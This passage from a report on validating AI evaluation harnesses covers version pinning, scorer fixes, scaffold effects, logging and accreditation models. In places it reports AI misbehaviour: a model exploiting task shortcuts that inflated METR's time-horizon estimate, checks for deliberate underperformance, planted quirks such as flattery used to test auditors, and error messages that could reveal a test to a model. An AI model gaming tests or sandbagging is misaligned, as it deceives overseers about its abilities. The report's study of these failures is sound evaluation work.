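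The main objection is that a planted trait may be easier to find than one that arises naturally. Researchers usually plant a trait by training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that this training left recognisable marks in the internal signals of 33 such models, even while they processed unrelated text. A tool could succeed by detecting the recent training, and might miss a trait that had developed gradually.

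Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested this objection. They trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as believing false facts about baking cakes or preferring Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Four tools for examining a model's internal signals gave very different results depending on the training method. Quirks mixed into a model's original training data, which is closer to how a natural trait would arise, were often harder to find than quirks added afterwards. Otherwise, no training method produced quirks that were consistently easier or harder to find across quirks, tools and types of model.

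This weakens planted traits as evidence that a tool works more than as evidence that it doesn't. An auditor that misses a trait the model plainly shows has a real weakness. If the auditor finds the trait, its success rate applies to models made in that way, and the rate for natural traits could be much lower. NIST's constructed disk images have a similar limitation.

Better test material can reduce the problem. Szablewski and colleagues' results suggest using several training methods for each trait and reporting results separately for each method. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes measuring how natural a model is by testing whether a classifier can distinguish its written reasoning from the original model's. An accuracy of 50% means the classifier is guessing. Testers should also include ordinary models with nothing planted in them to check for false positives, because an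 auditor that reports flattery in every model would correctly identify all the flatterers.

### Whether the benchmark measures the ability at all

Many critics of AI evaluation would say that attention to scorers misses the larger problem. A benchmark can have flawless answers and a perfect judge and still not measure the ability it is said to measure. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 and list weak construct validity among the systemic flaws of benchmarks. They selected mainly works critical of benchmarks, so the review shows how widely the concern is shared, but not how many benchmarks have the flaw.

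Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers, suggests asking what somebody claims, what they tested, and whether the two match. In one of its examples, a high score on GPQA supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice science questions, but companies have used such scores to claim "graduate-level reasoning", a broader ability that the questions only partly sample. A known-answer test would not detect this mismatch because it doesn't come from a fault in the harness.

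Statistics can close part of the gap. NIST's *New Report* on evaluation methods distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. The second has a wider margin of error because a different selection of questions might have given a different score. But this extends the result only to questions of the same kind, and can't show that answering them amounts to scientific reasoning.

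Making evaluations easier to verify may make the problem worse. The International Network warns that automatic grading favours abilities a machine can easily score over the ones an evaluator cares about. An evaluator who wanted a known-answer test could replace open-ended medical advice with multiple-choice questions. The scorer would become more reliable, but the score would be a worse measure of whether the model gives good advice.

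When questions have exact answers, an evaluator can check the scorer first and then ask what the questions measure. These steps can't be separated for judgements of harm, because experts who disagree about whether a reply is harmful often disagree about what harm means. Choosing whose labels to use therefore also decides what the benchmark measures. Validating a judge against those labels shows only that it applies the chosen definition consistently.

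The physics audit supports both sides. People had taken low scores as evidence that models struggled with physics, but much of the shortfall came from scorers and faulty questions. Thinking harder about what "physics reasoning" means would not have revealed that a program was rejecting an equivalent expression for the tension in a rope. The corrections brought GPT-5.6-Sol close to 90% on most of the benchmarks, but when Ansari and colleagues tried GPT-based agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, the agents did not fully solve any of them. Set problems and research require different abilities, so a policymaker would learn little about a model's research ability from an accurate score on set problems.

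## Pinning versions and deciding when to test again

A known-answer test covers one combination of harness, data, prompts and settings, and its result may no longer apply if any of them changes. Evaluators therefore need to pin versions, which means fixing and recording the exact version of every component used to produce a score. With that record, others can repeat the result or find out why a later score differs. Pinning does not make a score correct, because any fault in the pinned versions will affect every run in the same way.

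### What to fix and record

| Component | What to record | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The commit hash, which identifies one exact state of the code | Someone runs code from between two numbered releases |
| Packages | A lock file with the exact version of every installed package | The installer picks newer versions next month |
| Dataset | A hash of the file the harness loaded | The owner corrects questions but keeps the same file name |
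| Prompts | The template and the finished prompts | The harness or scaffold adds text to the template |
| Scorer | Its code version, extraction rule and reporting rule | A small edit changes old grades |
| LLM judge | Model identifier, prompt, grading criteria and settings | Another model applies the same criteria differently |
| Container image | Its digest, a hash of the contents | A label such as "latest" moves to a different image |
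| Scaffold | Commit hash, tools, and limits on steps and time | An agent gets a new tool or more time |
| Model | A hash of the weights, or the provider's full dated identifier | A short name moves to a newer model |
| Provider | Name, date of the run and known serving details | Two companies serve the same model differently |
| Inference settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, length limit and number of attempts | A default changes |

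The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record the model version, provider, commit hash and all settings, and warns that logs may be impossible to interpret without them. The other entries come from ordinary software practice.

Package versions are easy to overlook. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), a release of the Inspect Evals benchmark collection, depends on 15 other packages. It fixes the exact version of one, sets a minimum version for 12 and accepts any version of the other two. One of the 12 is Inspect, the harness, so two people who install the same release a month apart may run the benchmarks on different versions of it. Minimum versions make sense for a library that has to work alongside other software, but an evaluator also needs a lock file to fix the exact versions.

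For a stricter record, the evaluator can store a hash of each package. The UK AI Security Institute publishes hashes for the files in each Inspect release, and an installer can reject a file that doesn't match. Sutawika, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2026) deposited version 0.4.12 of LM Eval in a research archive as *EleutherAI/lm-evaluation-harness*, which gives evaluators a fixed copy to cite.

Recording LM Eval's version is less informative than it used to be. Since December 2025, its basic installation has left out the backends that run models, and users install those separately. A different backend can change a score drastically, as it did with the trivia scores for Llama-2-7B.

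### Hosted models and withdrawn judges

An evaluator who has a model's weights can keep them, along with the software that runs them. With a hosted model, the evaluator can pin only the model's name and the request settings. The provider might change how it serves the model without changing the name, for instance by lowering the maximum input length.

Regular checks can reveal large changes. Suppose an evaluator sends the same 200 questions to a hosted model every week, and 10% of the grades normally differ between two runs, half in each direction. The 95% margin for the weekly change in score is

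1.96 × √(0.10 / 200) ≈ 0.044

or 4.4 percentage points. A drop of eight points would call for an investigation, but the evaluator would probably miss a change in serving that cost two points. Comparing the length of replies and the number of refusals may help, since these can change even when the score doesn't. If a check does find a problem, every result since the last good check is in doubt, so frequent checks limit the damage.

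A hosted LLM judge can change in the same way, and its provider may eventually withdraw it. Before that happens, the evaluator should have the old and new judges grade the same stored outputs and compare both with human labels, since the two judges may make the same mistakes. If the old judge is already gone, the new one can grade the replies in the logs, and the evaluator can compare its grades with the old judge's saved ones. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) recommends revalidating the whole grading set-up after changing the model, because models respond differently to the same prompt and criteria. An evaluator who uses a judge with downloadable weights won't be forced to replace it, though it may grade less well than the best hosted model.

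### How often harnesses change

The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026) lists 116 releases of Inspect between 27 September 2025 and 26 September 2026, about one every three days, up from 101 the year before. LM Eval is released less often. EleutherAI released *lm-eval 0.4.11* (2026) on 13 February and *lm-eval 0.4.12* (2026) on 11 May, and Inspect had 30 releases in between. Anyone who installs LM Eval straight from its code repository gets changes more often than these release dates suggest.

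The report on NIST's forensic test of EnCase 6.5 came out two years after the test. A report that took that long would be useless to almost everyone running Inspect, which had 217 releases in the two years to September 2026. These figures don't show how often the vendor updated EnCase, so they don't compare the two tools' release rates.

Many releases can't affect a score, for instance because they only change how logs look on screen, but some can. Safety CLI's *inspect ai*, a copy of the release notes, shows that version 0.3.79 in March 2025 fixed how Inspect recorded scorers and metrics when it ran several tasks together. Earlier that month, version 0.3.72 changed the definition of a tool for operating a computer to suit Claude Sonnet 3.7. An agent using that tool might do better or worse on the same benchmark, even with no change to the tasks or scorer.

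LM Eval's developers give each benchmark its own version number and raise it when they change the implementation, which makes some changes easier to notice. The International Network recommends a three-part version number for evaluations. The first part rises when the design changes significantly, the second after additions or adjustments, and the third after a bug fix. The number doesn't show how much a change affects scores, and even a one-line bug fix can move a score by several points.

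### What to test after each kind of change

The amount of testing an evaluator has to repeat depends mainly on whether the change takes effect before or after the model replies. An evaluator can test a new scorer on old replies, but a new prompt requires new replies because the old ones answered a different prompt.

| Change | Smallest adequate retest | Stored results to regrade |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation only | Compare the new text with the test assertions and expected results | None, unless the reporting rule has changed. If it has, recalculate the headline scores |
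| Prompt template | Run a scripted model that saves its prompts, then a real model on the same questions with both templates | None. Run the models again before comparing scores |
| Answer extraction | Regrade the reference dataset, with new cases for the fault | All outputs scored with the old rule, for every model in the comparison |
| LLM judge, or its prompt or criteria | Compare its grades with human labels on replies from each model | All outputs the old judge graded, if their scores will appear beside new ones |
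| Dependency | Run the scripted model and regrade the reference dataset. If the package runs or calls models, run a reference model too | None if all prompts and grades match. Otherwise, all results from the affected part |
| Model provider | Send the same questions through both providers and check length limits | None. Run the model again and keep the old results under the old provider's name |
| Scaffold | Run the reference solutions, the do-nothing agent and the attacking agent, then a real model with both scaffolds | None. Run the agents again |

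Somebody has to classify each change, and they are likely to misclassify some when a release contains dozens. An evaluator can guard against these mistakes by running the scripted model after every change, even one that seems to affect only the documentation. The run costs almost nothing because it calls no real model.

When a release changes both the prompt and the scorer, the evaluator should first regrade the old outputs with the new scorer and then run the new prompt. The first step measures the effect of the scorer, and the second measures the effect of the prompt. Making both changes at once would show only their combined effect.

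### Correcting an extraction rule

A made-up benchmark of 200 multiple-choice questions shows how a fix to the scorer leads to a corrected score. The harness finds a model's answer with this search pattern:

`Answer:\s*([A-D])`

The pattern looks for "Answer:", skips any spaces and takes the next character if it is a capital letter from A to D. A user complains that Model X got no credit for the correct response "Answer: (B)", which the pattern missed because of the bracket.

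The developer first adds this reply to the reference dataset, with the grade that two people agreed on, and confirms that the old code fails the new case. The developer then changes the pattern:

`Answer:\W*([A-D])\b`

The new pattern skips punctuation as well as spaces and requires the letter to stand alone. The second condition fixes a fault nobody had reported. In a reply beginning "Answer: Both B and C seem possible", the old pattern took the B from "Both" and passed the model whenever B was the right answer.

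All the earlier cases in the reference dataset still pass, so the developer regrades the stored outputs of both models on the leaderboard.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the old pattern | 130 of 200 (65.0%) | 138 of 200 (69.0%) |
| Fails that become passes | 13 | 0 |
| Passes that become fails | 3 | 0 |
| Score with the new pattern | 140 of 200 (70.0%) | 138 of 200 (69.0%) |

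Model X's score rises by ten answers, and it moves ahead of Model Y. But 16 grades have changed, and somebody should read all 16 replies to check the new grades. They should also read a sample of the replies whose grades didn't change. They might find one that says "Answer: A closer look favours C", from which both patterns take the letter A. The developer could improve the pattern again or list this as a known limitation.

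The corrected entry should give the old and new scores, the scorer version that produced each, and the reason for the change. The correction takes perhaps an afternoon if the harness saved the full replies. If it saved only the extracted letters, Model X's bracketed answers would be blanks, and the developer would have to run the model again. That may be impossible if the provider has withdrawn the model.

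Real scoring faults can be larger. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a bug in HCAST, a set of tasks for AI agents, that led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%.

### Keeping a scaffold fixed or updating it

Evaluators who compare models over several years would like to keep everything except the model the same, but a scaffold built for last year's models may not show what this year's can do. Kirgis and colleagues note that training by model providers can reduce a model's performance in open-source scaffolds. A fixed scaffold could therefore become a worse test of new models.

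*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the code around a model often affects its score on long tasks more than the choice between leading models. The "harness" in the title is mainly the scaffold. In one of the paper's examples, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Pro with the same scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, and switching its scaffold to Claude Code raised its score from 45.9% to 55.4%. That 9.5-point gain is about twice the gap between the best and worst of the six models.

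Such leaderboard figures come from different teams, so Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment. They tested each combination of three models and three scaffolds twice on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal scaffold did not retry failed tool calls or shorten the record of earlier steps. The improved one did both, and the full one also checked its work and could return to an earlier state. The table gives the average percentage of tasks solved.

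| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

A different model ranked first with each scaffold. On average, the variance between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. The ratio is this high in large part because Zhang and colleagues chose models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard and made one scaffold deliberately basic. They don't claim that the ratio holds elsewhere.

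They also count six reversals out of a possible nine, where a reversal means that two models swap places between two scaffolds. Three of the six depend on a half-point lead that was a tie in the first of the two runs. The reversal between GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.1 is firmer. GPT-5.4 was 2.5 points ahead with the minimal scaffold and 2.0 points behind with the full one, though on 100 tasks each gap is only a few tasks.

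The table also shows why an evaluator can't convert old scores by adding a constant. Moving from the minimal scaffold to the full one raised GPT-5.4's score by 8.5 points. Adding 8.5 to GLM-5.1's old score gives 61.0%, but the model scored 65.5% with the full scaffold. The evaluator therefore has to rerun any older model that stays on the leaderboard.

Zhang and colleagues accept two ways to compare models. Evaluators can use one disclosed scaffold for every model, or they can test at least two models with at least two scaffolds and report how much the model and the scaffold each matter. They argue that a standard scaffold is not enough, because any scaffold suits some models better than others. They also acknowledge that, even with disclosure, a developer could try many scaffolds and publish only the most flattering one.

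The International Network's guidance resolves part of the conflict. It recommends always scoring every model the same way, but allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do. Evaluators who tune prompts and settings should use different questions from those used for the published score. Otherwise, the set-up may fit the scored questions rather than the ability being tested.

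Running both a fixed and an updated scaffold is the best choice when an important decision depends on the result, but it costs about twice as much as running one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, one scaffold cost between $66.50 and $78.27 across all three models, so the extra expense was small. It would be much larger for agents that work for hours on each task.

If an evaluator can run only one scaffold, a fixed one is better for tracking progress over time because its faults stay the same. An updated one is better for deciding whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous, since underestimating the model is a more serious mistake than overestimating it.

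### Records that let a reader check a score

Evaluators can regrade answers only if they keep the right records. The International Network asks for full logs of the model's inputs, outputs and interactions with its environment, and for separate logs of any LLM judge. Labels should show whether a log comes from debugging, development or the final test, so that nobody mixes trial runs into a published score. Kirgis and colleagues propose that each log include what the grader received, the criteria it used and its decision. Without these, a reader can't tell why an answer failed.

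Dubois and colleagues, who include staff from the UK and US institutes, also recommend recording each run's context. For a test of 40 cybersecurity tasks, they list the number of attempts, the token limit, the agent's tools, the container and the fact that nobody had explicitly told the agent it was being evaluated. Raw error messages are also worth keeping. In AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests, people later discovered that error messages contained the folder name "/benchmark/", which could have revealed to a model that it was being tested.

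In their example, Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs before searching the cybersecurity logs for refusals. This was reasonable for studying refusals, but a reader checking a success rate needs to know how many runs are missing and why.

The rollout card, proposed by Masters and colleagues, is a standard format for these records. It is a folder containing a manifest, five text files and, if necessary, a subfolder for large items. The manifest identifies the run and lists hashes of the files. The text files record:

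- events, such as messages and tool calls
- the tasks and their status, including failures
- which tasks depended on others
- notes added by the benchmark or by later researchers
- every change to the state of the run, with the old and new values

Corrections go in as new rows, and the old rows stay in place. The card also lists the name and version of each reporting rule behind a published score. A "drops manifest" beside each rule lists the data that the rule ignored or excluded.

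Suppose a developer reports that an agent solved 75.0% of 120 tasks. A reader could check this in five steps:

1. Compare the files with the hashes in the manifest, to make sure that nobody has altered them since the developer published it.
2. Count the outcomes. The card shows 84 successes, 28 failures and eight runs that ended in an error.
3. Apply the reporting rule. The drops manifest shows that it excludes errors, and 84 out of 112 is indeed 75.0%. Counting the errors as failures would give 70.0%.
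4. Read the eight errors. If the agent caused three of them by filling up the disk, the reader might count those three as failures and get 84 out of 115, or 73.0%.
5. Read some of the successes, especially unusually short ones, which Dubois and colleagues recommend checking for unintended shortcuts.

The reader can do all this without running the agent. However, a complete and unaltered card doesn't show that the developer published every run. The developer could run the test three times and release only the best result, and Masters and colleagues accept that their format can't prevent this.

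Storage is seldom an obstacle. Masters and colleagues' cards for 600 GPQA answers take up 3.2 megabytes, and those for 1,980 τ-bench runs take up about 180 megabytes. Detailed records of 1,056 runs with several cooperating agents take up 4.25 gigabytes. Confidentiality is a harder problem, because logs may contain private data or benchmark answers that could enter a future model's training data. A publisher can leave such material out of a card and note what is missing, or restrict access, but either choice means fewer people can check the score.

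Logs also make fault reports more useful. Generality Labs asks anyone who finds a problem in Inspect Evals to upload logs that show it, and reviews the logs to judge the problem's cause and severity.

### Retesting automatically

Many software teams run their tests automatically whenever someone changes the code. Harness developers can do the same with a scripted model and a reference dataset, and any difference in the result is worth investigating.

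Automatic tests with a real model cost more and are harder to interpret. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, running GPT-5.4 with the improved scaffold cost $22.19. Repeating that run for each of Inspect's 116 releases would cost about $2,600 a year. An organisation could afford this for one model and one scaffold, but probably not for every benchmark it uses. Masters and colleagues cite estimates that the total cost of evaluating leading models has been rising by a factor of 3 to 18 each year.

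Frequent tests with a real model also produce false alarms. If a team runs 116 tests a year and each has a 5% chance of reporting a change when nothing has changed, it will get about six false alarms a year. Developers who have investigated several false alarms may start to ignore real ones. They can reduce the problem by repeating a suspicious test before acting on it. They could also use real models only for testing changes that affect how the harness calls them, and for a final check before publishing a result.

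An evaluator can validate one version of the software, use it for a whole series of evaluations and move to a later one when there is a reason to. They don't have to adopt every release, even if the software changes every three days. Some people object that validation always lags behind software that changes this often, but for an evaluator who works this way, the lag only means going without new features.

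The objection is stronger when a new model comes out. Supporting extended thinking in Claude Sonnet 3.7 required a new version of Inspect, so an evaluator who wanted to test that feature could not stay on an older, validated version. This is also when people want results fastest. The evaluator can run the scripted tests, check the new code for calling the model, and publish the score with a note of what remains untested. Forensic laboratories make a similar disclosure when they use a new method in an urgent case.

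Gilda and Gilda propose giving every score an expiry date, after which readers would treat it as uncertain but not disproved. This suits hosted models, which can change without anyone noticing. It makes less sense for a pinned harness and a model with fixed weights, because the calculation stays the same even if the score becomes outdated as a guide to current models. Gilda and Gilda recognise that teams might repeat a test just to renew the date.

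Late validation is still useful if the evaluator has kept the logs. When somebody finds a scoring fault six months after publication, the evaluator can regrade the stored outputs and correct every affected score. A fault in the prompt or the scaffold is harder to correct because the models have to run again. If a provider has withdrawn a model, the evaluator can only mark its old score as unreliable.

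## Who could test and accredit AI evaluators

An evaluator can run all of these tests without outside help, but then anyone who relies on its scores has to trust that it ran them properly. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it", and safety evaluations inform decisions about whether a model is ready to deploy and which safeguards it needs.

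Users of the scores could get more assurance in four main ways. A public body could test harnesses and publish reports, as NIST does for forensic tools, or it could supply test kits for evaluators to run themselves. An accreditation body could assess evaluators under ISO/IEC 17025. Evaluators could also publish their own validation records.

### Comparing the four arrangements

| Arrangement | Cost | Speed | Independence | What it would miss |
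|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public test reports | High for the public body, little for evaluators | Weeks or months for each version | High | Private harnesses, local changes to the code, and mistakes in using it |
| Test kits | Moderate to develop, low to run | Minutes or hours once the kit exists | Low if evaluators choose which results to report | Conditions the kit leaves out, and everything outside the software |
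| Accreditation | High for each evaluator | Perhaps a year or more at first | Fairly high, though the evaluator supplies the evidence | Faults that neither the evaluator's validation nor the assessor's sample reveals |
| Published validation records | Low if the evaluator already keeps them | Immediate | None until an outsider checks them | Whatever the evaluator did not test or did not publish |

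A public body has no stake in a harness's reputation, and one report can serve everyone who uses the same version. But the body could not keep up with every release. If testing one version took two weeks of staff time, testing each of the 57 harnesses that Zhao and colleagues studied once a year would take two to three full-time staff, and testing all 116 versions of Inspect released in a year would take about five for that harness alone. The body would have to test only popular versions, and an evaluator who edited the scorer after downloading a tested version could no longer rely on the report.

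Test kits suit fast-changing software better because evaluators can run them after every update. NIST already offers forensic laboratories such a kit, called Federated Testing. But an evaluator could fail repeatedly, adjust the harness to suit the kit, and publish only the passing result.

Accreditation covers things a software test can't, such as whether staff recognise an implausible result, whether anyone corrects old reports after finding a fault, and whether a client has influence over the findings. It is also the slowest and most expensive of the four for an evaluator. Forensic units in England and Wales took an average of 19 months to complete it, and had to pay for validation and training on top of the assessor's fees.

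Publishing validation records takes little effort, and an outsider can repeat the tests if the evaluator includes the inputs, expected results and versions. Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues (2026), in *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, point out that evaluation work is harder for others to scrutinise when its methods, code and data are private. But even when records are public, someone has to take the time to check them, and an obscure evaluator's records may never get a careful reading.

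### How cryptographic validation works

NIST has combined test kits and accreditation in cryptography since 1995. US federal agencies that use cryptography to protect sensitive information must use validated products, so vendors have a strong reason to take part.

A vendor hires a laboratory accredited to ISO/IEC 17025 by NIST's accreditation programme, NVLAP. The laboratory tells a NIST server which algorithms, modes and key lengths the product supports, and the server generates test inputs to match. The laboratory runs these through the product and returns the outputs, which the server compares with the correct ones. If they all match, NIST adds the implementation to a public list, with its version and test environment.

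NIST's standard for the AES cipher includes an example in which the key is the 16 bytes from 00 to 0f, the message is 00112233445566778899aabbccddeeff, and the encrypted message must be 69c4e0d86a7b0430d8cdb78070b4c55a. A program that gets even one bit wrong fails. Other tests feed each output back in as the next input, 1,000 times between checks, so that an error at any step carries through to the result.

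Exact answers make several parts of this easier. NIST can generate as many new inputs as it needs and calculate the correct outputs with its own software, so leaked tests do little harm. A computer can do all the grading, which leaves laboratories no reason to disagree about the grades. The algorithms also change far less often than evaluation harnesses do.

The speed also depends on the answers being exact. NIST runs a separate programme for whole cryptographic modules, in which people review documents about the product that contains the algorithms. Vendors have often waited more than a year for that review.

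Testing against exact answers did not prevent a serious failure with Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator in a NIST standard. Outside cryptographers warned in 2007 that whoever chose its constants might be able to predict its output. In 2013, after press reports that the US National Security Agency had deliberately weakened the generator, NIST advised people to stop using it. An implementation could follow the standard exactly, pass every test and still be unsafe, much as an evaluation harness can work correctly and still run a bad benchmark. The validation tests also failed to reveal a bug that stopped the OpenSSL project's validated implementation from working at all in ordinary use, which the project disclosed in December 2013.

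### A similar test for evaluation harnesses

A public body could adapt this design by running a server that stands in for the AI model. The evaluator would connect its harness to the server, declare its reporting rule and run a public benchmark. The server would match each question to a prepared reply and return it.

For a benchmark of 200 questions, the server might choose a random pattern of 137 right answers, 51 wrong ones and 12 timeouts, then compare the reported score with the score the declared rule should give. The next attempt would use different numbers, so nobody could pass by copying an earlier result. The server would also record every attempt, so evaluators couldn't hide failed ones.

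The server could not check whether the evaluator used the same harness for its real evaluations, but an accreditation assessor could, by comparing the version in the test record with the versions in a sample of evaluation logs. This is a good reason to combine a kit with accreditation, since each checks something the other does not.

LLM judges would be harder to include. To test one, the server would send it replies that experts had already graded, and the judge would grade them too. The public body could not generate new examples automatically, because experts would have to grade each one. Its stock would therefore be limited, and the test would lose value if the stock leaked. It would also have to leave out replies on which the experts disagreed.

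### Security laboratories and matters of judgement

ISO/IEC 17025 also applies to laboratories that depend more on judgement. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating products such as firewalls and smart cards, accredited laboratories study a product's design and then try to break its security. They have no known answer to check their results against, because failing to find a weakness does not prove that there isn't one.

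The scheme's Common Methodology makes the judgements more consistent by giving points for how hard an attack is. Suppose a laboratory finds a way into a firewall. Under version 3.1 of the methodology, it might rate the attack like this:

| Factor | Laboratory's judgement | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to one month | 4 |
| Skill | Expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information only | 0 |
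| Opportunity to reach the product | Moderate | 4 |
| Equipment | Standard | 0 |
| **Total** | | **14** |

An attack with 10 to 13 points needs "enhanced-basic" ability, and one with 14 to 19 needs "moderate" ability. If the firewall only has to resist enhanced-basic attackers, this attack does not make it fail. But if a second laboratory decided that the attack needed only a proficient attacker rather than an expert, it would give 3 points for skill instead of 6, bringing the total to 11, and the firewall would fail.

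The points show a reviewer exactly where that disagreement lies, though they don't settle it. A certification body, usually part of a government or overseen by one, reviews the laboratory's work before issuing a certificate. AI evaluators could use a similar points system to judge how much a model would help an attacker. They would have to justify each rating, and a reviewer could ask two evaluators to rate the same transcripts.

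The scheme certifies one named version of a product. When the vendor changes the product, it writes an analysis of the effects. The certification body can extend the certificate if the changes are minor, but major changes go back to a laboratory. A customer may then have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a corrected version without a certificate.

AI evaluators could face the same choice if somebody certified individual versions of a harness. Accrediting the evaluator instead would avoid part of the problem because, as in digital forensics, the evaluator could correct a scoring fault immediately if it followed its own retesting procedure.

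### Guidance and testing in late 2026

Governments and companies produced substantial guidance on AI evaluation during 2026. The main initiatives either test models or advise people who do, and none is a programme for testing evaluators' software.

| Initiative | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | Draft, January 2026 | Advice on running automated benchmarks |
| International Network's best-practice document | Published July 2026 | Advice for third-party evaluators |
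| NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) | Launched summer 2026 | Tests of models on withheld data |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | In use since 2025 | Requirements for developers' evaluations of their models |
| OpenAI's paper on third-party evaluations | Published May 2026 | Advice on designing and reporting evaluations |

NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, voluntary guidance for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI, on 30 January and took comments until 31 March. NIST calls the practices preliminary. The International Network's document still cited the draft in July. In early December, the news list for the NIST centre behind the draft showed no final version, but the list also omits the January announcement, so this is only weak evidence that the draft was still unfinished.

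NIST had meanwhile moved on to other kinds of evaluation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a second draft, AI 200-2, which sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build evaluations around their own needs. A third draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027. In that title, "SI" stands for super intelligence and "uplift" means how much an AI system improves what a person can do.

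The International Network's guidance is the first best-practice document from a group of AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union. AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced it on 23 July, around the time of the group's meeting in Seoul. The document covers automated evaluations that already exist, and excludes advice on building new ones or interpreting the results. It also leaves out:

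- agents that use tools over many steps
- attacks on a model's safeguards
- expert assessments of specialised work
- a model's tendencies
- studies of human uplift
- open-world evaluations

These exclusions make the guidance manageable for new evaluators, but they leave out much of what a government would want to know about a dangerous model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends using established frameworks such as Inspect to reduce the risk of mistakes in custom code. This is sensible advice, but it makes testing those frameworks more important, because a fault in a popular framework could affect scores in ten countries at once rather than just one evaluator's.

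AITE tests models rather than evaluation software. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes a system in which data owners supply unpublished datasets and developers submit models for NIST to test on them. Keeping the data private prevents developers from training their models on it. The programme began with three tests and results from one model, and NIST plans to expand it to hundreds of tasks, datasets and domains. NIST's *FAQs* list the initial subjects as quantum dots, genomics and events in video, and warn that a model may perform differently on new data.

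The overview says NIST will provide the metrics and scoring but does not describe a known-answer test of the scoring software. NIST could add one without revealing the private data. It could submit a scripted model that gives a known number of right answers, check the score, and publish the result.

The EU code comes closest to requiring known-answer tests. Signing it is voluntary and helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter requires signatories' model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result is sound under the conditions of the test. A harness that dropped failed runs without reporting them would undermine internal validity, so passing a known-answer test would be useful evidence of compliance. The code does not require evaluators to be accredited.

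OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluators state whether they are measuring the most a model can do, comparing models, or testing safeguards. It also recommends that reports disclose the scaffold, the budget, and any checks for cheating, refusals, contamination, faulty tasks and deliberate underperformance. Like the comparison paper by Zhang and colleagues, it uses "harness" mainly for what this report calls a scaffold.

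Two of its examples show how much these details can matter. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person roughly 13 hours. After human reviewers excluded successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut, the estimate fell to about six hours. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests of hacking ability, increasing the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

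OpenAI also praises METR for re-evaluating models after moving from its own framework, Vivaria, to Inspect. That kept METR's comparisons fair, but rerunning real models could not show that either framework calculated the scores correctly. OpenAI's list of checks includes unfair scoring and unsolvable tasks, which known-answer tests can reveal, but it does not include evidence that the evaluator has run such tests on its software.

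### AI testing under accreditation

Some laboratories already test AI under ISO/IEC 17025, but their scopes are narrow. The Asia Business Daily reports that a research institute at Dong-Eui University in Busan, accredited by the South Korean body KOLAS, added ISO/IEC TS 4213 to its scope in 2024. That specification covers the performance of machine-learning classifiers, such as a program that sorts photographs of car parts into sound and defective ones. The laboratory can count how many parts such a program puts in the right group, provided someone has labelled them correctly.

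South Korea had started issuing such reports a little earlier. According to GCA Korea's *Second General Meeting of the Industrial Artificial Intelligence International Certification Forum Held*, a government-backed forum had designated accredited laboratories for six international AI standards. In June 2024, Hyundai AutoEver received the country's first AI test report based on international standards, for a vision system that detects surface defects.

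None of these scopes covers the dangerous capabilities or safety of a large language model. WISESTONE T, a Korean company, advertises both KOLAS-accredited test reports and its own "AI+" quality certificate, but accreditation for the reports would not automatically extend to the certificate. In China, CAICT's *CTTL issued the first LLM capability evaluation certificate for automotive service platform* announces a certificate for a language model from the car website Autohome. That certificate describes the model, not the laboratory's competence. To check whether a laboratory is accredited for a particular test, a buyer can ask for its scope and look for that exact test.

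Laboratories that want a wider scope can use more published methods than they could a few years ago. In February 2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Artificial intelligence—Large-scale model* (2025) project published GB/T 45288.2, a national standard that sets out measures and methods for testing how well large models understand and generate content. In November 2025, ETRI, a South Korean research institute, announced ISO/IEC TS 42119-2, an overview of AI system testing. The Asia Business Daily's *ETRI Establishes International Standard for 'AI Testing'* reports that the specification adapts existing software-testing standards to AI and that laboratories are likely to use it in accredited testing. An overview won't provide the expected result for a particular harness, so laboratories would still need to develop test cases.

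### Standardising too early

Critics could reasonably object that AI evaluation is too young for accreditation, since researchers still disagree about what evaluators should measure. In comments on the draft of AI 800-2, a Princeton University group argued that accuracy is not enough and urged NIST to cover reliability as well. An accreditation scheme based on the draft could have rewarded evaluators for carefully measuring accuracy, the less useful of the two.

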